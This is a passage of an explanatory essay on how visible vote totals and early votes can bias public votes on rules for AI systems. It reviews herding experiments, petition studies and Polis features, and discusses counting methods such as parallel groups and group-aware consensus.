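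The Reddit results combine the influence of the vote count with the influence of a post's position on the page. A convener who hides the totals but still sorts the rules by popularity removes only the influence of the count. The news-site experiment is better evidence about the effect of totals alone, but there seems to be no direct replication of it from the past few years.

Participants' own accounts won't establish whether the vote totals swayed them. Glenski and Weninger cite a survey in which Reddit users said other people's votes had little effect on their own.

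### Visible support in petitions and elections

Comments are very different from political decisions, so experiments on petitions and elections are a useful check. In *Social information and political participation on the internet*, Margetts, John and colleagues (2011) let people sign petitions and donate to causes. They randomly showed some participants how many others had already taken part, varying the number, and showed a control group no number. The effect depended on the number shown and was strongest for numbers above a million.

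This suggests that a counter is unlikely to attract people to a vote on AI rules. Most such votes have hundreds or a few thousand participants, and "412 people have voted" is unlikely to make anyone feel part of a mass movement. Petitions also differ from votes because a signature counts as both turnout and support. If a large number leads someone to sign, the experiment can't show whether it changed their opinion or persuaded them that signing was worth the trouble.

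Margetts and colleagues also reviewed older research on the bandwagon effect, in which people rally to the majority's opinion. The evidence was sparse, and the studies that did find an effect mostly told people that support was growing rather than what its current level was. A running total that participants can watch climb may therefore influence them more than a single figure would.

Later evidence is stronger. Farjam (2021), in *The bandwagon effect in an online experiment with real political organisations*, had participants vote on how to divide $1,200 among politically active groups. When participants could see polls, the most popular option gained 7 percent more votes on average, while both middling and unpopular options lost votes. The effect was similar across electoral systems and political issues. An option with 40 percent of the vote would rise to about 43 percent if the 7 percent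 is a relative increase, or to 47 percent if it means percentage points.

Studies of real elections have found similar effects. *Strategic Vote Timing in Online Elections With Public Tallies* (2024) cites work by Araújo and Gatto on Brazil's 2018 presidential election, when some people voted after official counts had come out. Those voters gave more support to the front-runner and less to losing candidates. The same paper cites a study of French presidential elections in which access to exit polls made people more likely to vote for the expected winner.

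Polls can also affect who votes. According to *Social conformity or attitude persistence?* (Farjam and Loxbo, 2023), seeing polls generally makes people with minority views less likely to take part. Some of the others adopt the majority view, and only a small group with extreme opinions resists both pressures. *Jumping on the bandwagon and off the Titanic* (2025) describes a laboratory experiment in which minority turnout was lower, and majority turnout higher, than standard theory predicts. In a vote on AI rules, these changes in turnout would make a popular rule look more popular than it is, even if nobody changed their mind.

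Evidence from elections probably overstates the risk of herding in one respect. When only one candidate can win, supporters of a hopeless candidate have a good reason to switch to someone with a chance. Participants who judge rules one at a time mostly lack this motive, because agreeing with an unpopular rule doesn't stop them from agreeing with others.

Another motive, saving effort, may be stronger. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, conclude that people follow the majority as a mental shortcut, while those who back the underdog are concerned about fairness. A paid participant with 25 rules left has good reason to take shortcuts, especially on a technical rule. Showing totals only on rules that people find easy would prevent some of this, but people also learn least from a total on those rules.

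### When enough votes would correct the result

A convener might hope that a large enough crowd will cancel out the influence of the totals. Kontalexi and colleagues work out when that happens. In their model, people rate an item one after another on a scale from 0 to 1, and each person sees the average rating so far. Someone whose private opinion is *r* and who sees an average of *x* gives a rating of

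λ × *x* + (1 − λ) × *r*

Here λ (lambda) measures how easily the person is influenced, from 0 for someone who ignores the average to 1 for someone who copies it. This is a different quantity from the λ in Tu and Goel's model of drafts. If λ doesn't depend on the displayed average, then after very many ratings the average settles at

μ − Cov(λ, *r*) / (1 − mean of λ)

μ (mu) is the average of everyone's private opinions, which is what the convener wants to know. Cov(λ, *r*) is the covariance between influence and opinion. It is positive if people who like the item are more easily influenced than people who don't, negative if the reverse is true, and zero if the two are unrelated.

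The model also works for agree/disagree votes if λ is the chance that a voter copies a randomly chosen earlier vote instead of giving their own opinion. The table shows the model applied to the essay rule, with true support of 60 percent.

| Chance that a supporter copies | Chance that an opponent copies | Support after very many votes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 10% | 30% | 66% |
| 30% | 10% | 54% |

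When both sides are equally easy to influence, the result is still right in the end, even though a fifth of all votes are copies. When one side is easier to influence, the result is wrong by about six points, and more voters won't fix it.

On many AI rules, visible vote counts seem likely to influence some voters more than others. In the inkblot experiment by Szymanski and colleagues, people who had been confident of their first choice changed it much less than others did. A few committed people might want a rule that many others mildly dislike, such as a ban on chatbots with human names. The supporters would mostly keep their opinions and some opponents would copy them, so the rule's measured support would be too high.

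The order of the rules can also change if support for some is distorted more than for others. If another rule has 63 percent true support and both sides are equally easy to influence, it stays at 63 percent, and the essay rule, at 66 percent, overtakes it. Kontalexi and colleagues point out that rankings are reliable only if the distortion is the same for every item, which would rarely happen by chance.

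Nobody has measured λ in a vote on AI rules. This simple model also assumes that people respond in proportion to the average, which may be wrong. If the pull of the average depends on how far it is from a person's own opinion, the ratings can settle at more than one level, and a few early voters may determine which one.

### What Polis shows

Polis doesn't put a total on the voting card, so Dana wouldn't learn that 80 percent had agreed just before she voted.

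Polis can show a summary of the results below the voting card. Hypha's *Listening at Scale with Polis* describes what participants see. A dot marks the participant's place on the opinion map. It moves a little after each vote and gradually drifts into one of several coloured areas, one for each opinion group. Clicking on a group shows which statements its members tend to agree or disagree with, and how strongly. A button marked "Majority Opinion" shows what most people think across all the groups.

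Polis' *Conversation Analytics* explains that Polis leaves people with fewer than seven votes off the map because it has too little information about them. A participant's dot should therefore appear at about the seventh vote, when most people still have many statements left to vote on. If the statements listed for a group include some that the participant hasn't reached, the participant can see how the group voted on them before voting.

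The map might also influence people in a way that a single total wouldn't, because it shows them which group they belong to. Holder and Bearfield (2023), in *Polarizing Political Polls*, warn that charts of the gap between Democrats and Republicans may encourage viewers to adopt their own party's position. Groups on Polis have no names or history, so loyalty to them is probably weaker. But someone who learns that people like them oppose a rule might still find that persuasive.

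The Computational Democracy Project's *Configuration Scenarios* page advises conveners to turn the map off if they are worried that live results will affect votes, and on if transparency is important to them. It also suggests that the map might encourage people to look for consensus on a contentious issue, but says this is an untested hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the map changes votes, so a convener who turns it on to build consensus can't treat that consensus as something the participants already shared.

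Conveners who embed Polis in their own websites need to decide before the page first loads whether participants will see the map. The Computational Democracy Project's *Embed Code* explains that Polis stores this setting on the first load and ignores any later change to the code, so the convener then has to change it on the administration page. The setting applies to the whole conversation, so comparing people who see the map with people who don't requires two separate conversations.

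It isn't clear whether participants in Collective Constitutional AI saw the map. Huang and colleagues describe a page with instructions, a voting card, answers to common questions and a contact form, but mention no display of results. This makes it more likely that the map was off, but the description isn't detailed enough to be sure. If it was on, people could have looked at the results from about their seventh vote, well before the 30 votes they needed to propose a rule.

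Nobody seems to have run an experiment on AI rules that randomly showed vote totals to some participants and hid them from others. Anthropic's and OpenAI's public exercises had other purposes, and a fair comparison needs enough participants for two or more separate votes. Organizers must therefore rely on evidence from comments, petitions and elections.

### The case for showing totals

Participants may reasonably want to see what is happening to their votes. If only the convener can see the results, people have to trust that it won't close the vote when the results suit it or start promoting the rules it likes. Publishing every vote afterwards, as Collective Constitutional AI did, addresses much of this concern, though it doesn't show whether the convener watched the results during the vote. The convener can also fix the closing date in advance and keep its staff from seeing the totals until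 then.

Totals also help people choose what to read. Someone who opens a page with 500 comments can't read them all, and a high score is often a better guide than the time a comment was posted. This is a strong argument for showing totals on a discussion site, but a fairly weak one on Polis, where the software chooses which comments people see. For a students' union that lists every proposal on one page, the strength of the argument is somewhere in between.

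A visible count can make people feel that somebody is listening. The discussion site Tildes hid the vote counts on comments for about a week, then restored them and asked users what they thought. In the most popular comment on Tildes' *Comment vote counts are now visible again*, a user said the site had felt lonelier, because votes had been the only sign that people had read a comment without replying. The same user thought they had probably used the site more while the counts were hidden. Another user missed the counts as a way to judge their own comments.

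Several others preferred the week without counts. One said the numbers had stopped affecting their opinion of a comment, and that they felt less urge to reply angrily to a popular comment they disagreed with. Another said they wrote more naturally when they weren't thinking about popularity.

These opinions come from people who cared enough to reply, and nobody measured whether votes or comments changed. They are more useful for listing the pros and cons than for judging how large each one is. The loneliness probably matters less in a vote that people visit once for a few minutes than on a site they visit every day. It may matter most to the minority who propose rules, because they have no other way to know whether anyone read their proposals.

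Some Tildes users suggested showing a comment's vote count only to the person who wrote it. In a vote on AI rules, the page could privately show someone that 41 people have read her proposal, while hiding how they voted from everyone, including her. She would know that people had seen her idea, and other voters would have no count to influence them.

### When to reveal the results

Discourse has built-in settings for the main options. Conveners can show results always, only to people who have voted, only after the poll closes, or only to staff. They could also show how many people have taken part without showing how they voted.

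| What the page shows | What a voter knows beforehand | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Totals at all times | How everyone so far has voted | Every vote after the first few may be influenced |
| Totals on a statement after the person votes on it | Nothing about that statement, but the results on earlier ones | People can change their vote, or learn what the crowd tends to like |
| Totals after the person has finished | Nothing, unless somebody else tells them | Early participants can pass on the results |
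| Totals after the vote closes | Nothing | Most participants may never come back to see them |
| The number of participants only | How many people took part | Probably motivates few people in a small vote |

One compromise is to hide each result until the person has voted, but this works only if votes are final. Otherwise a voter can click anything, look at the total and change their answer. BetterVoting's *Preliminary Results*, the guidance for an online voting tool, recommends that anyone running a serious election either hide results until voting closes or stop people from editing their ballots.

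Even when votes are final, a participant who sees the result after every statement soon learns what other people like. By the 20th rule, Dana might know that the crowd approves of nearly everything about honesty and dislikes most restrictions. She could then make a good guess at the total for the essay rule before she saw the count. She could also use what she has learned to propose a rule that she knows will be popular.

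Glenski and Weninger describe a study by Wu and Huberman that compared two platforms. On one, users saw earlier ratings before giving their own, and opinions tended to end up either neutral or at a polarised consensus, with new ratings reinforcing old ones. On the other, users saw earlier ratings only after giving their own, and ratings followed regular patterns. This fits the idea that delaying the totals helps, but the two platforms' users may have differed in many other ways.

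It is safer to show people the results only after they have voted on all their statements and their votes are locked. Participants still get something in return for their time before they leave the page. The remaining risk is that they tell people who have not yet voted. Students on the same course may well share a screenshot, while members of a national survey panel are unlikely to know one another. The risk also grows the longer voting stays open, since a result that leaks on the first evening can influence the rest of a two-week vote.

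Showing the counts only after voting closes removes that risk, but if people returned as rarely as they did in Gelauff's Polis data, more than nine in ten would never see the outcome unless the convener sent it to them. To do that, the convener needs participants' email addresses or a survey company that can pass on a message. Waiting and then sending out the result is worth the effort when a vote will decide something, such as which rules go to a university's governing body.

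Showing only turnout reveals less, but the convener has to show it for the vote as a whole, because a separate count for each statement can reveal how popular it is. Polis's weighted order favours popular statements, so a rule with 300 votes is probably more popular than a rule of the same age with 40. The page should therefore tell Dana how many people have read her own proposal only if the software shows all statements about equally often. Where people can only vote in favour, as in a petition, the number of votes is the level of support.

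Another suggestion from Tildes was to cap the displayed count at ten votes per comment. Later voters would not know whether a rule had narrow or overwhelming support, but they would still see the first ten votes, which are the most likely to be misleading. Hiding totals for a set period at the start instead protects the early votes from influence and gives later voters a more reliable count, though that count may still influence them.

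Whatever the convener decides about totals, it should check whether the software reveals voters' names. By default, Discourse's bar charts show anyone who can see the results how each user voted. Students voting on a rule about their own use of chatbots, with their lecturers on the same forum, could feel more pressure from this than from any total. The convener has to change such settings before the vote opens because, as BetterVoting notes, hiding results later doesn't undo what people have already seen, saved or shared.

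## How early votes can decide which rule wins

Even if seeing the running total changes only a few votes in a hundred, each changed vote is added to the total that the next person sees. These small effects can build up enough that the same public, if it held the vote twice, would choose a different rule each time. Whether that happens depends largely on how people react when one option takes a narrow lead.

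### How an early lead grows or fades

Suppose people vote on two rules for how an AI handles school essays. Under "Refuse", the AI declines to write them. Under "Coach", it helps students plan and revise their own. Sixty percent of people prefer Coach. The voting page shows which rule is ahead, and some voters choose the leader regardless of their own preference, or pick at random if there is a tie. Everyone else votes for the rule they prefer.

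Suppose 30 percent of voters are followers and the first vote goes to Refuse. The next person then has a 58 percent chance of choosing Refuse too. That is the 30 percent chance that they are a follower plus the 28 percent chance that they are not a follower but prefer Refuse (40 percent of the remaining 70 percent). Refuse now tends to gain votes faster than Coach, although most people prefer Coach. The table shows the long-run results for different shares of followers.

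| Voters who follow the leader | Refuse's share of new votes while it leads | Refuse's share of new votes while Coach leads | Chance that Refuse wins | Chance that two separate votes pick different winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 46% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 52% | 32% | 10% | 17% |
| 30% | 58% | 28% | 25% | 38% |
| 50% | 70% | 20% | 38% | 47% |

If fewer than about 17 percent of voters choose whichever rule is ahead, a lead for Refuse eventually fades, because Refuse gets less than half of the new votes even while it leads. Above 17 percent, the lead can become permanent. With 30 percent of voters following the leading rule, Refuse wins one time in four and settles at 58 percent of the vote, which would look like clear public backing to anyone who saw only that vote. If Coach stays ahead instead, it settles at 72 percent.

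The outcome depends a lot on the first few voters. When 30 percent of voters are followers, Refuse has a 46 percent chance of winning if it gets the first vote, and a 10 percent chance if Coach gets it. Once Refuse is ten votes ahead, Coach has only about a 4 percent chance of ever catching up.

Voting may close before an early lead disappears, even if the lead would eventually do so. When 10 percent of voters are followers, Coach gains on Refuse by about 8 votes in every hundred, so a ten-vote lead for Refuse takes 125 votes to disappear on average, compared with 50 if there are no followers. The average statement in Collective Constitutional AI received only about 139 votes in total, so voting could easily have closed before such a lead disappeared.

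Early votes are much less likely to defeat a clear favourite. If 80 percent of people preferred Coach, Refuse could keep a lead only if more than 37.5 percent of voters were followers. The same arithmetic applies to "Agree" and "Disagree" votes on a single rule. Most rules in Collective Constitutional AI were very popular, so unlucky early votes would rarely have caused one to be rejected. The risk is greatest for contested rules and for closely matched versions of the same rule.

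Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The marginal majority effect*, prove a more general version of this result. They compare two quantities:

- *M* is the jump in an option's chance of being chosen when it moves from just behind its rival to just ahead.
- *d* is the gap between the two options' chances of being chosen when they are equally popular.

If *M* is larger than *d*, the less appealing option can lock in. With many voters, the probability that it does so is at least

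2(*M* − *d*)(1 − *d*) / [(1 − *d*)(1 − *d* + *M*) + 2*M*]

In the essay example with 30 percent followers, *M* is 0.30 and *d* is 0.14. The formula gives a minimum of 17 percent, and the exact figure for this simple case is 25 percent. The minimum is lower because it has to hold for any pattern of influence with the same *M* and *d*.

The jump makes a small lead dangerous. In the model by Kontalexi and colleagues, people instead copy in proportion to the current average, so a lead of 51 to 49 barely affects anyone, and an early lead fades if both sides are equally easy to influence.

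### The same songs in eight separate groups

In the news-site experiment with planted up-votes, researchers followed each comment only once, so they couldn't tell how much its score might have varied if voting had started over. To measure that, they have to run the same vote several times with separate groups of similar people.

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes the Music Lab experiments, which offered 48 unknown songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of whom came from a website for teenagers. Participants chose which songs to listen to, rated them, and could then download them. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The software randomly assigned the others to one of eight groups, where they also saw how often earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song. Every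 song started with zero downloads.

In the first of two experiments, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each person. In the second, the groups that could see download counts saw the songs in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top.

Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song gets the same number of downloads and close to 1 if one song gets nearly all of them. In both experiments, all eight groups that saw the download counts had more unequal results than the group that didn't. Sorting the songs by popularity made the results even more unequal.

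They measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two groups. If a song had 5 percent of downloads in one group, 3 percent in another and 2 percent in a third, the differences would be 2, 3 and 1 percentage points, or 2 points on average. Some difference is inevitable, so for comparison they randomly split the people who saw no counts into two halves, 1,000 times. Songs' shares differed more between the groups that saw counts than between these halves, and differed most when the page sorted songs by popularity.

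A song's quality, which the researchers measured by its popularity among people who saw no counts, still mattered. The best songs rarely ranked low and the worst rarely ranked high, but the rest could rank almost anywhere. Market share was least predictable for the best songs, because a hit could be modest or huge. Rank should matter more to a convener who keeps every rule above a cut-off, and rules of middling popularity are the most likely to land on the wrong side of it by luck.

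A visible count in Music Lab could influence which songs people played as well as which ones they downloaded. Some of the effect therefore came from exposure, so the experiment is more like a students' union listing all its proposals on one page than like Polis.

### Policy positions that switched parties

Choosing songs is very different from voting on rules. *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) provides the closest evidence on policy, from two experiments with 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans.

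In the first, 2,271 people said whether they agreed with 20 statements on unfamiliar issues that might become controversial. The researchers had tested the statements beforehand to find ones on which people had few settled opinions. They randomly divided participants into ten groups. In eight groups, each person saw which party's members had so far been more likely to agree with the statement, shown in words and by red or blue lettering. In the other two, people saw nothing about earlier answers.

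Seeing the party leanings more than doubled the average gap between Democrats' and Republicans' rates of agreement. Among people who identified strongly with a party, the gap was 29 percentage points with the information and 10 without it. Among everyone else, it was 21 points with the information and 8 without it.

Which party agreed more with a statement was largely a matter of luck. On 13 of the 20 statements, the party more likely to agree in one group was less likely to agree in another. Between any two of the eight groups, the more supportive party changed 49 percent of the time, about what chance would produce.

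At least one of these statements was about AI. Krisch (2019), in *Political Polarization Driven by Chance, Not Ideology*, reports that Democrats were the party in favour of using AI to spot online criminals in one group, and Republicans were in another. Another statement was about robot lawyers, and in one group most Democrats agreed with it and most Republicans didn't.

The early voters mattered a great deal. The party gap among the first ten people to answer a statement had a correlation of 0.67 with the gap among everyone who came later. The gap in the two groups without party information predicted how the other groups would divide much less well, with a correlation of 0.18. Macy and colleagues give this second figure as 0.43 elsewhere in the paper, which is still below 0.67.

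The second experiment was a game in which 2,310 players could win $100 by predicting which party would be more likely to agree with each statement. They saw the same party information, then chose an explanation for the party's position, made their prediction, and gave their own opinion. The researchers expected the prize to strengthen social influence, but that influence seems to have weakened. Players went against the visible leaning in 38 percent of their predictions. The groups without party information now predicted the results better than the first ten players did, with a correlation of 0.69 compared with 0.42.

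Macy and colleagues think that choosing an explanation drew people's attention to the statement itself. If so, a convener could weaken herding with little effort by asking people to pick a reason before they vote. But the experiment wasn't designed to test this, and the extra question would take time that people could spend voting on other rules.

These results show how arbitrary a position on an unfamiliar issue can be, but they probably overstate the risk for votes on AI rules. Party loyalty is a powerful cue, and the survey questions brought it to mind with the words "as a Democrat" or "as a Republican". Most votes on AI rules don't show participants a cue like this. The nearest equivalent is the Polis map, which shows opinion groups without names.

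The parties can switch sides on a statement without changing its overall support. Suppose two groups each have equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. If 65 percent of Democrats and 35 percent of Republicans agree in one group, and the figures are reversed in the other, total support is 50 percent in both, so a ranking by total support would not change. A score that rewards agreement across parties by multiplying their support rates would be lower in both groups than if half of each party agreed, since 65 percent times 35 percent is less than 50 percent times 50 percent.

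### Which kinds of question lock in

Other experiments with separate groups found that early leads disappear. In *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, Gelastopoulos and colleagues tried to work out why by reanalysing three datasets, including the answers from Macy's first experiment and from van de Rijt (2019).

| Experiment | What people answered | What they saw | Questions on which the naturally weaker side finished ahead in at least one group |
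|---|---|---|---|
| van de Rijt | Mostly matters of taste, such as which picture they preferred | Number of votes for each option | 0 of 7 |
| Macy and colleagues | Whether they agreed with policy and cultural statements | Which party was more in favour | 19 of 20 |
| A trivia experiment | Visual puzzles, art history and geometry | Number of votes for each option | 13 of 30 |

The figure of 19 is higher than the 13 that Macy and colleagues reported because it compares each group with the people who saw no party information, rather than with the other groups.

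In one group of the taste experiment, with 3,500 people per question, the less attractive option started with a false lead of about 110 votes to 10 but still lost on all seven questions.

Whether *M* was larger than *d* explains most of these differences. The weaker side finished ahead in 103 of the 280 groups where *M* was larger, but in only 8 of the other 249. Gelastopoulos and colleagues mostly estimated *M* from the same answers they were trying to explain, which makes the theory appear to fit better than it does. When they estimated *M* from one part of the data and tested the theory on another, they found more moderate support.

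It's hard to say which kinds of questions rules for AI would most resemble. In the trivia experiment, the jump was largest for geometry, which required expertise many people lacked, and smallest for visual puzzles that anyone could attempt. A rule about publishing system prompts may be like a geometry question for most voters. A rule about essays is probably closer to a matter of taste, since nearly everyone has been to school and has a view.

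How a page displays earlier votes also matters. Macy and colleagues showed only which party was ahead, because when people see exact numbers, each vote for the trailing side makes the lead look a little smaller to the next person. They believe this is why the groups in Music Lab were gradually converging on the results of people who saw no counts. A label such as "Most people agree" is therefore riskier than a percentage. Percentages still carry some risk, because people in the other two experiments often responded to which option was ahead even though they saw only numbers.

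### Early signatures on petitions

In those experiments, people answered whatever appeared on the screen. Petition sites are a test of whether early support also matters when people can ignore a proposal.

In 2014, van de Rijt and three colleagues published four field experiments in which they gave random people or projects an early success (described in Healy, *success breeds success up to a point*, 2014). On the petition site Change.org, they added 12 signatures to 100 of 200 new petitions. Over the next two weeks, the boosted petitions gained an average of 2.32 more signatures, and the others gained 1.74. About 66 percent of the boosted petitions gained at least one more signature, compared with 52 percent of the rest, according to University College London's *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014). The difference in average signatures was not statistically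 significant, since chance would produce a gap like this about 8 percent of the time if the added signatures had no effect.

The experiment may have been too small. The petitions came from different people and concerned different causes, so some would have attracted far more support than others anyway. With only 100 petitions on each side, that variation could hide a real effect of half a signature.

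van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016), in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, therefore repeated the test with more statistical power, meaning a better chance of detecting an effect if there is one. They used 400 petitions instead of 200 and wrote them all themselves, so that the petitions differed much less. Each asked a US state to raise taxes on income or wealth. They also varied the number of starting signatures more widely, from 5 to 59, using volunteers who supported all the petitions.

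| Starting signatures | Later signatures, everyone | Later signatures, only from people who signed a single petition |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.13 | 0.47 |
| 23 | 4.06 | 0.51 |
| 41 | 4.33 | 0.62 |
| 59 | 4.49 | 0.81 |

Petitions with more starting signatures attracted more support, but the result is statistically significant only in the last column. Most of the later signatures came from people who signed many of the petitions, including one who signed 321 of the 400. These people were probably not judging each petition separately, so leaving them out is reasonable. The effect is tiny in any case. The researchers estimate that it takes about 150 starting signatures to produce one additional signature.

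This is a fair measure of the effect of the signature count alone, because Change.org promotes only popular petitions on its homepage and 59 signatures were far too few to qualify. Where popularity also brings a better position on the page, the combined effect could be much larger.

Every petition in the 2016 study began with at least five signatures, so the study can't show the effect of the first few. Another of the 2014 experiments suggests that this earliest support matters most. On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, 32 percent of projects that received no gift from the researchers later attracted a donor, compared with 74 percent of those given one small donation and 87 percent of those given four. Four donations had far less than four times the effect of one, and the difference between the two results wasn't statistically significant.

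These diminishing returns limit how far an early advantage can grow, but they also mean that a single early supporter can help a proposal considerably. One up-vote may make a rule look like a real suggestion rather than one that everybody has passed over.

### When visible votes help

Visible votes can also help a crowd find good material. Celis, Krafft and Kobe (2016) tested this in *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems*, using short online courses in programming and art. Ten people wrote explanations for each lesson, and groups of 25 then up-voted the ones they found good. Three groups could see the votes so far, with the most popular explanations at the top. A fourth group saw no votes, and the explanations appeared in random order. New learners then studied the two most popular explanations from one of the groups and took a test.

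Learners felt they had learned significantly more from explanations chosen with visible votes than from those chosen with hidden votes. They also reported learning more than people who studied explanations picked by experts. Average test scores were higher with visible votes than with hidden votes, but not significantly. Professors who graded the explanations saw little difference between those chosen with visible votes and those chosen with hidden votes.

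Celis and colleagues suggest that herding may have helped by drawing attention to explanations that people would otherwise have overlooked. Herding could also help in a pool of several hundred AI rules, where separate votes are spread thinly. However, the evidence is limited because only one group had hidden votes, so the result for that method depends on 25 people's choices. The groups with visible votes also saw a sorted list, so it is impossible to tell whether the vote counts or the order helped.

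Celis and colleagues also make the broader point that nobody has shown that the most popular item in a private vote is the best one. A test can settle which explanation is best, but it can settle only part of the question of which AI rule is best. Researchers could measure whether students learn more from a chatbot that coaches them or one that refuses to write essays. But two people who accept the same findings could still disagree about whether an adult student should be free to get an essay written. No test can settle that disagreement, so there is no equivalent of a test score for deciding whether visible votes led to a better rule. Even so, a win that depends on who voted first is arbitrary, whatever one thinks of the rule.

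Another reason for optimism is that people can be wary of a majority whose members have influenced one another. Richardson, Davis and Keil (2025), in *Agenda setting and The Emperor's New Clothes*, asked people to imagine a team of five choosing between a yellow and a blue model plane. One member privately preferred yellow and the other four preferred blue. They voted aloud, and the member who preferred yellow went first.

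When the description called the first voter "very popular", 88 of 118 participants expected at least one teammate to vote yellow as well. When it didn't mention the voter's popularity, only 46 of 120 did. Most participants expected the teammates to still prefer blue in private. They also saw the second vote as pivotal, with nearly three-quarters expecting all later voters to match it. When the member who preferred yellow voted last, only about 15 percent expected anyone else to vote yellow.

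In another of their experiments, participants saw five votes in a row for the yellow plane but learned nothing about the voters' private opinions. They still tended to think the yellow plane was better, but were less confident if the first voter was popular. People can therefore discount a majority when they have a reason to doubt it.

An online vote gives people little reason to suspect that early voters influenced the others. A total of 160 out of 200 doesn't show who voted first or whether anyone admired them. Richardson and colleagues cite earlier experiments, without any popular or powerful figures, in which people trusted a unanimous group just as much when its members had heard each other's answers as when they hadn't. Participants in Richardson and colleagues' own study judged an imaginary team and didn't vote themselves.

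### What a few early votes are worth

Anyone who wants to push a rule gets far more from early votes than from late ones. In the essay example with 30 percent followers, three supporters of Refuse who arrange to vote first raise its chance of winning from 25 to 72 percent. If they vote after the first 200 votes, when Coach leads by 144 to 56, they have practically no effect on which rule wins.

*Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) describes a later version of the Music Lab experiment, with 12,207 participants. The researchers reversed the order of the songs' true popularity and showed participants the false figures. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but this didn't hold for the market as a whole.

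Nobody has to cheat for this to happen. The convener's colleagues may try out the page on the first morning, or a student society may send its members the link before most people have heard of the vote. Deleting test votes and inviting people in random batches would make the first voters more typical of the rest, but the first few votes would still count too much unless the convener also hid the totals, at least until plenty of people had voted.

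### Running several separate groups

If the totals have to stay visible, the convener can run the vote in several parallel groups, as the researchers did. The convener assigns participants to groups at random, shows them only their own group's totals, and adopts only the rules that win in most groups, so a lucky early lead in one group can't decide the result.

The table applies this to the essay example with 30 percent followers, assuming each group is large enough for a winner to settle.

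| Condition for adopting a rule | Refuse adopted | Coach adopted | Neither adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins in a single group of everyone | 25% | 75% | Never |
| Wins in at least 3 of 5 groups | 11% | 89% | Never |
| Wins in at least 4 of 5 groups | 2% | 62% | 36% |
| Wins in at least 5 of 9 groups | 5% | 95% | Never |

Requiring a rule to win in four of five groups makes a mistake very unlikely, but it produces no decision more than a third of the time. That can be useful, because when a rule wins in three groups and loses in two, the result probably depends heavily on chance. The convener could put such rules to a new vote with the totals hidden.

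Separate groups also make it harder for a few early voters to make their rule win. Three early votes for Refuse in one of five groups raise its overall chance of winning from 11 to 21 percent, compared with a rise from 25 to 72 percent in a single group. To raise it further, supporters would have to vote early in several groups, but random assignment stops them from choosing their groups.

The main drawback of dividing participants into groups is that smaller groups give less precise results, so the convener needs enough participants to make every group's result meaningful. Moderators have hardly any extra work if everyone votes on the same finished list of rules, but if people can still add proposals, someone has to match similar rules across groups before counting how many groups chose each one.

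Parallel groups protect only against luck that differs from group to group. If opponents of a rule are easier to sway than its supporters, visible totals will inflate its support in every group, and it could win in all of them. A slanted seed statement that every group sees could also bias them all in the same direction. Participants could also share results across groups, and the groups would then no longer be separate.

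A convener who can hide the totals needs only one group. If 1,000 people voted on the two essay rules without seeing any results, Coach would win virtually every time.

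## Turning votes into a list of rules

Once voting closes, the convener needs a counting rule, a procedure for turning votes into a list of rules. How much a distortion in the votes matters depends on the counting rule. Suppose visible totals raised support for the essay rule from 60 to 62 percent. The extra two points would get it adopted if the convener required 61 percent support, but would make no difference if the convener required only a majority.

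The effect of herding also depends on whether the convener fixes the required score or the length of the list. If herding raises support for every rule by two points, more rules reach a fixed score, but the top 50 stay the same. If herding raises support for only some rules, those rules can push others off a list of fixed length, including rules on which nobody's vote was influenced.

### Counting supporters or measuring support

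The simplest method is to count "Agree" votes. This is fair when everyone votes on everything, but participants in 18 Polis datasets saw, on average, only 18.2 percent of the statements, according to *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (2025). A raw total therefore partly reflects how many people saw each rule. Polis's weighted routing makes this worse by showing rules that happen to do well early to more voters.

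The share of voters who agree doesn't have this problem, but it is unreliable when few people have voted. Polis smooths it by adding two votes, one of them an "Agree", as it does in its routing formula. The table compares the methods for three made-up rules.

| Rule | Votes | "Agree" votes | Share agreeing | Smoothed share | Low end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 150 | 75% | 75% | 69% |
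| B | 60 | 51 | 85% | 84% | 74% |
| C | 6 | 6 | 100% | 88% | 61% |

Rule A ranks first by raw totals, and rule C ranks first by share, even after smoothing. Ranking by the low end of the interval puts rule B first, which seems the most sensible choice here. But this method penalizes rules that were added late, because even good ones have wide intervals.

A list of the most popular statements can leave out a large minority, even when the share of people who agree with each statement is measured perfectly. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* points out that if 51 percent of people agree with one set of statements and 49 percent with another, the list contains only the first set.

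### Group-aware consensus

Group-aware consensus is meant to prevent this. Polis estimates the rate of agreement in each opinion group and multiplies the estimates together:

score = *P*₁ × *P*₂ × … × *P*ₖ, where *P* = (1 + *A*) / (2 + *N*)

For each of the *k* groups, *A* is the number of "Agree" votes and *N* is the total number of votes, including passes. A pass therefore lowers the score as much as a "Disagree" does, which is another disadvantage for rules with technical wording.

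Suppose one group has 65 percent of the participants and the other has 35 percent. A rule that 86 percent of each group supports scores 0.74. A rule with 98 percent support in the large group and 64 percent in the small one has the same overall support but scores 0.63. Small and colleagues say this scoring method helps protect against a tyranny of the majority.

The worry is realistic. In a project that OpenAI funded, every session included a few people who thought it was always wrong to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions, and majority voting produced results they strongly opposed. The Collective Intelligence Project has since used group-aware consensus to help other groups, including Sri Lankan journalists and people returning from long prison sentences, write AI constitutions.

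The score ignores the size of the groups, so a group with 5 percent of the participants can block a rule as easily as one with half of them. It also favours vague rules. CIP's *Community Models* observes that people easily agree on ideas like "be fair" but find it much harder to define what they mean in practice. One principle on the public's list in Collective Constitutional AI tells the model to choose the response with "the most good qualities", which is hard to oppose but gives the model little guidance.

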